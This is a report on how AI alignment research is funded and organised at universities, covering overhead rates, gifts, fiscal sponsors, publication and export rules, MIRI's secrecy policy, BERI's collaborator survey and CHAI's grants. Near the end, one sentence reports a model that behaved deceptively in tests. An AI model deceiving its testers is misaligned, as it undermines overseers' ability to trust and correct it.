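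Alignment donations pass most of these tests easily because the donors seldom want to own the research results. SFF by default requires grantees to release their intellectual property under open licences. This is a condition, but it gives the donor no rights that the public doesn't also get, so Pittsburgh could probably still treat the money as a gift.

Schmidt Sciences generally prefers gifts, which it makes through a simple letter. Its grants need an agreement signed by both sides, with clauses on governing law, intellectual property and indemnification. A funder that makes a gift by letter gives up most of its legal means of forcing the university to deliver something, and much of its say over how the work changes after the money arrives.

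Schmidt Sciences keeps some control by funding multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, each dependent on the team's annual report and progress. This protects the donor but makes it harder for universities to offer researchers time, one of their main advantages, because a professor with one year of funding can hardly promise a postdoc three years. Schmidt will pay several years in advance for particular posts if the law or a university's rules require it, as in France, but not if the university merely prefers to plan ahead.

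A gift can carry more overhead than a grant, so it makes sense for donors to ask about a university's gift fee before choosing between them. Brandeis' *Gift Overhead Assessment* sets a 20 percent charge on gifts, with exceptions for financial aid and building projects. The university collects the charge as the group spends the money. If this means 20 percent on top of each expense, a $1,000,000 gift buys $833,333 of research, less than a grant of the same size with a 10 percent overhead cap. Endowments pay the charge on their annual payout, plus an extra 7.9 percent for three years.

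### Three routes for the same money

A donor can also avoid the university's accounts by paying an outside charity that supports the researchers. One such charity, Ashgro, is a fiscal sponsor, which means it takes on projects that have no charity status of their own, receives donations for them and handles their legal and financial administration. Its fees start at 5 percent of the money it receives. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative works differently, since the researchers it helps stay on their university's payroll.

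The table compares the routes for $1,000,000.

| Route | Who controls the account | Reaches the research | What the funder can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant with a 10% cap | University research office | $909,091 | Agreed project, budget and reports |
| Gift | University | $1,000,000 with no fee, $833,333 at Brandeis | Little beyond the stated purpose |
| Fiscal sponsor with a 5% fee | Outside charity | $950,000 | Whatever the charity has agreed to |

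The outside charity looks attractive on these figures, and it is usually faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its donors normally pay within about 20 business days of approval, although checks by a donor-advised fund (an account through which many philanthropists give) can add one to three months. A university office can then take a long time to release the money, as Oxford's did with some grants to the Future of Humanity Institute.

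But the outside charity can't easily pay a doctoral student's tuition or put a postdoc on the university's payroll. If it pays for people who work in university rooms, the university has to cover their overhead with no income from the grant, and may reasonably object. Fiscal sponsorship also creates a problem for professors. At Ashgro, the project legally becomes the sponsor's and its leader becomes the sponsor's employee. At the University of California, such a second job needs prior approval and counts towards the 39-day limit, so a professor who used this route to save on overhead would use up some of those days.

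The best choice depends mostly on what the money will buy. A grant or gift to the university makes sense for students and postdocs, whom only the university can enrol or appoint. An outside charity is better for paying contractors, running events and hiring engineers at short notice. A group that needs both can split the money, as hybrid arrangements with a support nonprofit do.

### The attempt to cap federal overhead

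In February 2025 the Trump administration tried to bring federal overhead rates close to what foundations pay. NIH announced a flat rate of 15 percent in place of each university's negotiated rate. *The Indirect Cost Rate War* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of a university with $100 million a year in NIH grants, whose overhead payments would typically have fallen from about $55 million to $15 million. Three other federal agencies announced similar caps.

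Universities and their associations sued over the NIH cap. A federal court blocked it within weeks, and an appeals court ruled against it in January 2026. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American mathematics and computer science, announced its own cap in May 2025. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, thirteen universities and three associations sued the next day, and a judge struck the cap down seven weeks later.

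Congress then barred NIH's parent department, in its spending law for 2026, from changing the way it pays indirect costs, as Granted AI's *The 15% Cap That Almost Broke University Research* reports. After 14 months the administration stopped defending the cap in court, according to Granted AI's *The 15% Overhead Cap Is Dead*, but in April 2026 its budget proposal for 2027 again asked for a 15 percent cap at NIH. Universities thus still had their negotiated rates in May 2026, and the administration needed Congress to reverse its recent ban before it could impose the cap.

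The universities did not defend the old system as it stood, and in April 2025 ten associations began work on a replacement, the FAIR model. It would list many of the costs now combined in one percentage as separate items in each project's budget, so that funders could see what they were paying for. A pure mathematics project would then presumably cost less to support than one with a wet laboratory. The Science Philanthropy Alliance, a group of private science funders, contributed ideas and staff time but took no formal position, according to the Joint Associations Group's *FAQ on JAG Effort and FAIR Model* (2025).

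The dispute affects private donors even though the caps never applied to them. NIH had defended its 15 percent cap partly by pointing out that foundations pay no more than that, so philanthropic caps became an argument for cutting public money. Universities have been able to accept 10 percent overhead from a foundation partly because the government paid much more. If a federal cap took effect, they would have less money to cover the shortfall and more reason to turn such grants away. The FAIR model could also raise the price for private donors, because a foundation that caps overhead but pays direct costs in full might be charged for some of the old overhead as direct costs.

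Harvard has already become less willing to accept low overhead rates. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, a pilot rule that took effect in November 2025, requires foundation grants to its arts, sciences and engineering faculties to include at least 15 percent for overhead on everything except capital equipment. If a funder pays less, the professor has to make up the shortfall, for example by charging part of their academic-year salary to the grant. A Harvard computer scientist could still accept a $1 million grant at Coefficient's 10 percent rate, but the overhead would fall about $45,000 short, leaving about $864,000 for research instead of $909,000.

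## Rules on publication, ownership and dangerous findings

A grant agreement usually settles who may publish the results. Universities want their researchers to be free to publish, but some alignment nonprofits want to be able to withhold information hazards, which are true findings whose publication could cause harm. For example, a theorem that explains how a model learns a skill might also help an AI company train a more capable model.

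### Why universities refuse secret research

With limited exceptions, the University of California takes on research only if it can publish or otherwise release the results promptly, partly because the same work goes into journal articles, seminars and student dissertations. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) rules out classified research and any terms that "require sponsor approval of publications". Brown University's *Openness in Research Policy* also bars sponsors from modifying papers, and the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* forbids giving sponsors "veto or censorship authority".

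Sponsors can usually delay publication briefly to read a draft. The limit is 30 days under the University System of New Hampshire's *Openness, Access, and Participation in Research and Scholarly Activities*, 60 days at Oregon and 90 days at Stanford.

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, spells out what counts as secrecy. Stanford will not host a research programme if

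- any part of the grant documents is unpublishable,
- an outside sponsor is likely to restrict publication for more than 90 days, or
- the work depends so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access could not take part fully.

The last condition would probably rule out a project in which a nonprofit shared unpublished theory with a professor but not with the professor's students.

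Secrecy is hardest on doctoral students, who need a thesis that others can read. Stanford does not award degrees for secret theses, and students there should not start on a topic that has a substantial chance of leading to one. The dean of research can approve a longer publication delay if the investigator will be free to publish by a set date. Even then, faculty may not put a student on the project if the delay could hold up the student's thesis. Secrecy can also hurt professors' chances of promotion, because Stanford ignores work in promotion decisions unless its whole Advisory Board can examine it.

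These rules limit what a university may promise to outsiders. They mostly don't require anyone to publish, so a professor who decides that a theorem is too dangerous can keep it private. This is harder at UC San Francisco when the project has outside funding. UCSF's *Academic, Legal and Financial Policies of Contracts and Grants* requires a report to the university with the essential data and final results, and makes notebooks and other original records university property.

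Some researchers have turned down offers because of these rules. In the blog post *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021), a Stanford researcher describes declining data from outside organisations more than once in under three months because the terms restricted publication.

### The export-control exemption

American universities also have a legal reason to avoid publication restrictions. US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods, and explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in California.

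Export controls in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) exempt technology and software that result from fundamental research and are "intended to be published". Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that such research qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

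Researchers can lose the exemption by accepting limits on publication. A sponsor may check a draft for its own proprietary information or delay it briefly to protect a patent. The regulations do not list a private sponsor's review for dangerous ideas as permitted, so a project could lose its exemption if a nonprofit has the power to stop a paper. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells staff that they can't use the exemption if a sponsor has to approve publication. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that complying with a sponsor's restrictions can expose the investigator and the university to penalties.

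The export rules can also apply once a researcher or institution decides to keep a technology restricted, even if no sponsor asked for secrecy. If researchers accepted restrictions on publication, the exemption from these rules returns when those restrictions end.

Even without the exemption, a theorist would probably not need a licence to share a theorem about learning, because the rules require licences only for certain technologies, destinations and people. The professor would still have to check before discussing it with foreign students. The check matters at Stanford, which refuses export-controlled information if the access limits would disadvantage a foreign member of a research group, according to the university's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy*.

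### Nonprofits that hold findings back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment around 2003, went furthest toward secrecy. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen in a field where researchers routinely post papers online before peer review.

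Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance what a theory will lead to. He thought a successful theory of alignment might turn out to be like either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Alignment theory of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot classify a photograph by itself, but machine learning grew out of it.

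He also reported that MIRI's researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they might have to publish, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. He doubted that outsiders would miss much, since most of MIRI's ideas were still half-formed. He expected the policy to speed up research overall, but conceded that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific feedback. He said that having fewer collaborations with outside researchers on the same problems would be "a real cost".

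In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the undisclosed research he was most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI still kept most of its other research undisclosed by default, but it had published some, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong. MIRI (2024) reports that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. It now ranks research below both policy and communications.

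*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes how secrecy worked on a small MIRI team in 2022 and 2023. Ideas that came from Soares could not leave the team's "info bubble" without his approval. The team was meant to absorb his way of thinking, so its members could not easily tell which ideas were their own, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his models from the team because they were close to insights about AI capabilities. Kwa later talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

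Kwa's account is direct evidence that secrecy can delay useful criticism, but secrecy may not have caused these failures. He also blames the team's inexperience and poor communication, and most ambitious theoretical research fails anyway. A MIRI employee, commenting on MIRI (2025), called a research push of 2020–21 the right bet but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The same employee thought MIRI's agent foundations team, which had published much of its work, had produced many ideas that became foundational to how AI safety researchers discuss agency.

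Conjecture, an alignment company, instead made non-disclosure its default so that it would consider each result's long-term effects before release rather than try to limit the damage afterwards. Timaeus warned at its launch that advancing singular learning theory and drawing more scientists into alignment could each speed up AI capabilities. It promised to set up institutional arrangements for handling the risk by the end of the research sprint then under way, but did not describe them.

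Resolution, which people from Timaeus helped to found, plans to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review". Dual-use results can be used for both good and harm. Resolution expects openness to make work with other organisations more fruitful, but did not say at launch who would do the reviews or whether they would cover outside co-authors. A university would not object to a review that binds only Resolution's staff, but Harvard could not accept a grant that let Resolution block a professor's paper.

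### Who owns a joint paper

Nobody can own a theorem, because copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the idea, and US patent law excludes pure mathematics. The only way to control a theorem is for everyone who knows it to keep it secret, by choice or by contract. The owner of code, however, can usually refuse to release it.

The University of California's *Copyright ownership* (2021) determines copyright ownership in joint works separately for each author. The table shows who would normally own each person's contribution to a paper written by a UC professor, a doctoral student and a nonprofit's engineer.

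| Author | Text | Code | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Professor | Professor, unless it is a sponsored project's deliverable or used unusual university resources | University |
| Doctoral student | Student, unless written mainly as a university employee | Student, with the same exception and the professor's | University, if the student is its employee or used its research facilities or grants |
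| Nonprofit engineer | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit, unless the engineer used university research facilities or grants |

The nonprofit owns its engineer's writing because US copyright law treats an employer as the author of anything employees write as part of their jobs ("work made for hire"). Freelance contractors usually keep their copyright unless they sign it over in writing. A support nonprofit that hires a contractor for a university group should therefore get a written transfer before the work starts.

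The University of California (UC) claims more when the group invents something. Its *Policy on Inventions, Patents, and Innovation Transfer* (2024) gives UC ownership of intellectual property "wholly or partially created" in its employment, in its research facilities, or with gifts and grants that pass through it. Outsiders who use those facilities or funds must sign the same acknowledgement as employees. An engineer whose contract already gives all inventions to the nonprofit could therefore promise the same invention to two organisations.

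The wording of these promises can decide who owns an invention. In the University of California's *Patent Policy and Acknowledgment*, employees "do hereby assign" inventions made in the course of their university jobs. This transfers future inventions automatically, whereas "agree to assign" only promises to transfer them later. Stanford lost a patent dispute with Roche because of this difference, in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2011. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to the university, then signed a form at an outside company that assigned them immediately, and the company's claim won.

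The University of Melbourne's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2024) is more demanding for joint projects. It requires a clear written agreement before staff or students create intellectual property with an outside party. Newer doctoral students on collaborative projects must also assign their intellectual property to the university, except the copyright in scholarly works. When Timaeus launched, it had a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, which would presumably have had to sign any written agreement with the university at that time. The University of Auckland's *Intellectual Property Created by Staff and Students Policy* requires employees with posts at two institutions to take reasonable steps to tell both, so that the institutions can negotiate.

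An open-source licence avoids much of this trouble by letting anyone copy, use and change the code on stated terms. Only the owners can grant one, so everyone who owns part of the code should agree first. They can't take back copies that other people already have. A group funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which requires such licences by default, should ask about exceptions before it writes anything it might want to withhold.

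### A hazardous result halfway through

In a hypothetical case, a professor, a doctoral student and a nonprofit's engineer start a one-year project at an American university that follows Stanford's rules on publication and UC's on ownership. The university and the nonprofit each pay their own people, and no one signs an agreement. After six months, the team proves a theorem that predicts which training examples a network needs to learn a skill. The engineer uses it to write code that cuts training costs by a third. The nonprofit judges the result dangerous and wants to withhold it, but the professor wants to publish it and the student has planned a thesis chapter around it.

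| Party | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Keep its code private, take its engineer off the project, ask for a delay | Stop the others from writing up the theorem |
| Engineer | Refuse to be an author | Release the nonprofit's code without permission |
| Professor | Publish the theorem in new words, or choose to hold it back | Release the nonprofit's code, or require the student to write a secret thesis |
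| Student | Put the theorem in the thesis | Earn the degree with a secret thesis |
| University | Support publication, or agree to a short delay | Give the nonprofit a veto by contract |

The nonprofit has more influence over the joint manuscript than over the theorem. Journals generally expect every author to approve a submission, so the engineer can delay the paper by refusing. The professor and student can then write their own version and credit the engineer's contribution. US copyright law would generally let any co-owner publish even the joint draft, but in Australia a co-owner would normally need the others' consent.

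If the professor agrees to hold the result back, the student loses the most, because they would need a new chapter and perhaps another six months of funding. The student did not break Stanford's rule on thesis topics, since nobody expected secrecy when the student chose the topic. The professor should also ask the university's export-control office whether foreign members of the group can keep working on the result.

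A grant from the nonprofit would give it little extra control over publication. The grant contract could allow it up to 90 days to comment on a draft, and it could decline to renew the grant, but it could not veto publication.

A short agreement at the start would have prevented most of the argument:

- The nonprofit has 30 days to comment on each draft. After that, the authors may submit it.
- Each side keeps its code in a separate repository and licenses it to the other for this project only. The nonprofit can then withhold the training code while the professor publishes the theorem.
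- An adviser whom both sides trust gives an opinion on any suspected hazard within those 30 days, but the authors make the decision.
- The student's thesis relies only on material that neither side can withhold.
- Any delay the authors choose has an end date, and the export-control office reviews it first.
- If the project ends early, each side may continue with the ideas and keeps the code it wrote.

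The university would not sign a clause that let the nonprofit suppress the theorem permanently. A nonprofit that needs this power should do the work with its own staff.

### Whether to withhold theory

The best argument for withholding a theorem is that publication can't be undone, whereas a group that withholds a result can still publish it later. The uses of a theory are also hard to foresee. Early theory has few readers, so a delay may do outsiders little harm.

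The main drawback of withholding research is that fewer people check it. Others may also find the same result independently, and secrecy then gains little time and wastes their effort, as MIRI acknowledged in 2018. In the dialogue with Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa suggested working in public until a team starts producing impressive results and then going private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team would have some warning.

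The value of secrecy depends largely on how quickly companies can put a theory to use. Soares argued that secrecy matters less if powerful AI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence how companies build it. Resolution believes superintelligence may arrive within a few years, which fits its preference for openness. But AI models like those Resolution plans to use in its own research could help AI companies turn a published theorem into a better training method within weeks. The companies could also use them to rediscover a withheld theorem, which makes secrecy less useful.

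MIRI's record makes it hard to justify withholding an entire theoretical programme. Withholding code that has already made training cheaper is easier to defend, because other researchers can still check the underlying theorem without it.

### How often the two sides clash

There seems to be no public record of a university and an alignment nonprofit disputing whether to publish a joint result. The refusals at Stanford concerned data from outside organisations and were unrelated to alignment.

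The absence of public disputes is weak evidence of harmony. If the side that wanted secrecy won a dispute, there would be no paper for anyone to notice. University contract offices can reject clauses in drafts that outsiders never see, and the Stanford refusals are public only because the researcher blogged about them. People who want secrecy can also avoid universities, as MIRI mostly did by keeping its undisclosed research in-house. Its policy probably prevented some collaborations that might have led to disputes. University records of thesis embargoes and rejected contract terms would be much better evidence.

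## A survey of university groups helped by an outside nonprofit

Slow hiring and purchasing probably delay far more university projects than disputes over dangerous results do. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps research groups avoid these delays. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded the charity in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath took over in 2020. BERI supports work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Most of the groups it helps study AI, though not all work on alignment.

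BERI also asked the researchers it had helped what difference its support had made. Their answers, from January 2022, are the closest thing to a measurement of what a support nonprofit adds to a university group.

### From a request to a payment

BERI keeps donors' money in its own accounts and spends it on behalf of a research group. Its director at the time, writing as sawyer (2022), in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, gave examples of what groups ask for:

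- a software engineer, web developer or copy editor
- a research assistant for one month, at two days' notice
- monthly software subscriptions
- payments to contractors abroad
- goods from a supplier the university doesn't use

In a later call for applicants, BERI added food, equipment and an Uber account for travel. A theory group needs fewer of these things than a robotics lab, so it probably gains less. It may still want assistants, travel for visitors and subscriptions to AI models.

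A vacancy that BERI advertised in April 2026 is a good example of a request. Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics lab at Princeton wanted a part-time assistant to help with research operations, publications and outreach. The post was for 10 hours a week at $35–50 an hour, for six months at first. That comes to between $9,100 and $13,000 before payroll taxes. Together with BERI's descriptions of its staff's duties, the advertisement suggests roughly these steps:

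1. The lab tells BERI what it needs, and they agree on the hours, pay and term.
2. BERI advertises the post and runs the hiring round.
3. BERI works out whether the new assistant is legally an employee or a contractor, and writes the contract.
4. The assistant works for the lab, and BERI pays them from the budget it holds for that project.
5. BERI extends the contract if someone raises the money.

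If the assistant goes on BERI's payroll, BERI is the employer, so it withholds taxes and is normally liable for what the assistant does at work. Princeton still employs the professor and the students and remains responsible for the lab. If the assistant damages university equipment, for example, liability is harder to determine and would depend on what the two institutions had agreed.

BERI can owe back taxes and penalties if it classifies an employee as a contractor. In its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, BERI singles out AB 5, a California law that presumes most workers are employees unless the hirer can show otherwise. It also mentions employers of record, companies that formally employ a worker in another country on a client's behalf. A tax filing published by Siviq describes BERI's strategy as taking on "ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator" for projects.

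A few core staff run BERI, and the rest work inside the research groups. In 2023 the embedded staff included two machine learning engineers, whose pay and benefits came to $182,185 and $150,987, according to the tax return in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A professor who hired them through the university would have had to fit these sums into its salary scales.

The core staff's work is mostly small tasks. In October 2024 the deputy director of BERI reported spending 35 percent of the past year on direct support for university groups, such as hiring rounds, reimbursements and purchases. The deputy's time log for the previous two weeks had 80 entries, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours.

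### What the researchers reported

BERI sent its survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. It favoured people it had helped recently, 47 of them in 2021, and added some earlier collaborators who had worked with it closely. The survey was anonymous, and 28 people replied.

| Share of a respondent's BERI-assisted projects that | Average answer | Number of answers |
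|---|---|---|
| would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% | 28 |
| would have happened, but more slowly or with more effort | 54% | 28 |
| became slower or harder because of BERI | 1% | 23 |

The first two figures add up to 89 percent, so respondents presumably thought the remaining 11 percent of projects would have gone just as well without BERI. The 1 percent comes from a single respondent who answered 20 percent, while the other 22 answered zero.

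BERI also published the respondents' anonymised comments. One respondent praised "simple, straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI. Five of the ten favourable comments praised the respondent's contact at BERI, who was probably Bernath in most cases, since BERI had no other core staff at the time. The survey results may therefore partly reflect one person's ability rather than the merits of this type of organisation.

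Only two respondents had real complaints. One found about 90 percent of BERI's advice good, but would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. The other lost BERI's support on leaving their organisation, because the support depended on that affiliation, and had to move their operations elsewhere. They probably needed the help most during that move.

### How far to trust the percentages

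Thirty of the 58 people didn't reply, and those who found BERI useful were probably more likely to reply. The average for all 58 would be 17 percent instead of 35 if none of the nonrespondents' projects had depended on BERI, and 69 percent if all of them had.

The averages also count every respondent equally, however many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had a single project that needed BERI and another had nine that did not. Their average answer would be 50 percent, but only one project in ten would have depended on BERI. BERI acknowledged this problem in a footnote, but nobody can correct for it without knowing how many projects each person had.

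Respondents were judging a free service they presumably wanted to keep. Anonymity makes flattery less likely, but it doesn't help people guess what would have happened without BERI. A professor who says a workshop would never have taken place may be underestimating how hard they would have pushed the university's events office. The groups had also sought or accepted help, so they probably had more trouble with their universities than the average group.

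The figure for harm is the least certain. Five people skipped that question, perhaps because they had nothing to report. If each had answered 20 percent, the average would have been about 4 percent, which is still low. But people BERI served badly may have stopped working with it before 2021, and the survey would mostly have missed them.

The survey also had no questions about the quality of the projects. A project that happened only because of BERI could have been a new website or an important experiment. The answers combine all of BERI's fields, so they can't show how much alignment research BERI made possible.

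The finding that BERI usually saves researchers time is still believable and is consistent with how slowly universities approve things. Even on the sceptical reading of the replies, BERI saved researchers a good deal of effort. The 35 percent figure is much weaker, and a donor should not treat it as the share of BERI's spending that led to new research.

BERI doesn't seem to have published another collaborator survey. Its *Transparency* page links to annual reports and audited accounts for 2020 to 2023, but an audit doesn't assess whether the help was useful. Other organisations offer even less evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, a page about similar services for independent projects, has testimonials from satisfied users, including the director of the research group Epoch, who credited the team with freeing "hundreds of hours".

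BERI could get better evidence with fairly little extra work. Its staff already track their time closely, so they could also record how many days each hire or purchase takes and compare this with the university's usual time. Because BERI chooses among applicants, it could also compare the groups it accepts with those it narrowly rejects.

### From 14 groups to more than 100

BERI first worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, then in May 2020 invited applications from a wider set of university groups and individual researchers. According to BERI, it had 14 collaborations at the time of the survey and was working with 22 research groups by July 2022. BERI (2024) reported that it was working with 37 university groups by early 2024 and had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. Its full-time core staff had grown from one person to two.

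The latest figures are harder to compare. In April 2026 BERI counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. BERI's 2026 home page gives a headline figure of more than 150 groups and projects since 2017, but the text further down gives the number supported as over 115. Both figures seem to include projects outside universities, so the rise from 37 doesn't mean BERI's university work tripled.

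The number of groups is also a poor guide to how much help BERI gives, because a group that gets a few software subscriptions counts the same as one with a full-time engineer. In 2024 BERI spent $3.73 million on its main university programme, which covered groups at seven universities, and $0.20 million on its trial programme, where it works with a wider range of groups on a smaller scale.

The survey's results also may not apply to BERI today. In 2022 one person knew all 14 collaborations and could answer requests quickly. BERI now has over 100 to look after, so it may have better systems but less time for each group. It described the deputy director's job in 2026 as covering what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation.

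### The move towards independent projects

On an earlier home page, BERI called university research groups its "primary focus". By 2026 it said it offered both university collaborations and fiscal sponsorship of independent projects. Ashgro explains that such projects need a sponsor partly because some foundations and donor-advised funds give only to public charities.

The two services put the researcher in very different positions.

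| | Help for a university group | Fiscal sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of the lead researcher | University | Usually the sponsor |
| Employer of extra staff | Support nonprofit | Sponsor |
| Recipient of grants | University, support nonprofit or both | Sponsor |
| Responsibility for the project | University, apart from what the nonprofit hires or buys | Sponsor |
| Price to the researcher | Free at BERI | A share of income, from 5% at Ashgro |
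| If the researcher leaves the university | Help can end | Project can continue |

BERI had shifted its spending before it changed its home page. In 2023 its largest programme was MATS, the mentoring programme outside the universities, and BERI employed both of MATS's co-directors. In 2024 it passed $1.52 million to MATS Research, a separate charity, which suggests the programme was becoming independent.

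| BERI's programme spending | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3.72 million | $3.22 million |
| Main university programme | $2.26 million | $3.73 million |
| Trial university programme | $0.22 million | $0.20 million |
| University share of the total | 40% | 55% |

University work therefore grew in both money and share in 2024, even as BERI prepared to sponsor more outside projects. These figures end before most of BERI's recent growth, so the balance may have changed since.

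Fiscal sponsorship could have solved the problem of the respondent who lost BERI's help. A researcher who leaves a university today could ask to become a sponsored project and might keep the same staff and accounts, which makes leaving less risky. BERI's help may keep some researchers in universities by making life there more bearable, but it may also lead others to leave sooner.

### Costs and donors

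BERI spent $7.57 million in 2024, according to its tax return on Siviq. Management and general costs were $413,157, or 5.5 percent of the total. That share looks low next to university overhead, but it excludes the time core staff spend on programmes and the university's own overhead.

Donors cover most of these costs, which lets BERI offer universities a free service. Its income from services rose from $279,826 in 2023 to $673,250 in 2024, perhaps because of fees from sponsored projects.

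BERI has few donors. By July 2022, Jaan Tallinn had given it more than $7 million, Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million. For 2020 to 2024, Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists nine grantmakers that gave a total of $19.6 million, including $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation manages funds for other donors, so the list doesn't show who chose to support BERI. BERI names only donors who agree to be named.

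Some donors pay for the same research through both a university and BERI. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $59,400 to support Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley, which studies how AI agents can work with people, and made a separate gift to the university. It also funded work on AI standards through a $713,000 grant to BERI and another grant to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (Open Philanthropy, 2024). A group funded this way can lose both sources at once if the donor loses interest.

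BERI also takes on some of the risk that a donor's money must be returned. It received $100,000 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. In February 2024, BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. Its 2023 tax filing lists $389,745 in returned grant funds, which may include the FTX money.

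BERI had little spare money to absorb such shocks. In 2024 its income fell by 21 percent and it spent $1.81 million more than it received. It ended the year with $4.31 million, but donors had restricted $3.42 million to particular purposes. The remaining $0.89 million would have covered about six weeks of total spending. Its finances seem to have improved since, with more than $8.26 million in grants in 2025.

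## Grant and output records of alignment centres inside universities

One of BERI's earliest clients, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, has an unusually full public record for a hosted centre. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded it in 2016. Its main donor, Open Philanthropy, published its reasons for funding the centre and a forecast of the results, and CHAI has published counts of its papers and graduates.

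### The grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of the centre |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 | 2 years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | 2 years | Machine learning researchers and other help for CHAI |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | More research and student training |

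The first grant was mainly an attempt to build the field of AI safety. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject, and hoped more of them would work on it as a result. It also thought that people already in the field might spend more time on it and do better work. It had been studying how philanthropists create new fields, and had the impression that successful attempts very often included new academic centres. It trusted Russell, who seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

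Russell already had about $2.1 million from the Future of Life Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed most of it, and the Leverhulme money was spread over ten years. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a new centre without substantial extra funding. CHAI therefore probably would not have been founded without Open Philanthropy's grant, at least not in 2016.

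Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so other donors would have had to supply nearly half of that $2 million.

The extra money in 2019 went mostly outside the university. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists the $200,000 for students and postdocs. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* lists more than three times as much for BERI in the same month, including a year's support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Donors seem to have funded trainees through the university and skilled staff through BERI.

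Open Philanthropy's only stated reason for the 2021 renewal was that a larger multi-year commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The renewal averaged $2.4 million a year, more than double the first grant's yearly average but about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had once thought the centre could eventually spend.

CHAI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which had given it more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 percent of the money from these three donors. The three Berkeley grants in the table add up to $17.7 million, and the difference is probably due to Open Philanthropy updating the amount of the 2021 grant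 in April 2024.

### Since January 2026

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the five-year renewal to January 2021, so it ended around January 2026. It is unclear what has funded CHAI since. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its Berkeley grants showed no later grant to the centre. CHAI may have had money left over, or donors who don't publish their gifts.

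Some funding for CHAI's people has come by other routes. Anca Dragan, a CHAI faculty member, received $775,000 for her own lab in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Sometime after February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI to provide CHAI's interns with stipends, software and computing power. One student who started in autumn 2025 has a Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, and another has had a fellowship from the US defence department.

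Russell was still a professor at Berkeley in 2026, when he commented on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. His comments appeared in The Information's article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which takes its headline from him.

If CHAI's money ran out, the centre would probably shrink slowly instead of closing at once. The professors would keep their salaries and students could finish on fellowships or teaching jobs, but the centre would stop hiring postdocs and holding workshops.

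### Who works there and who employs them

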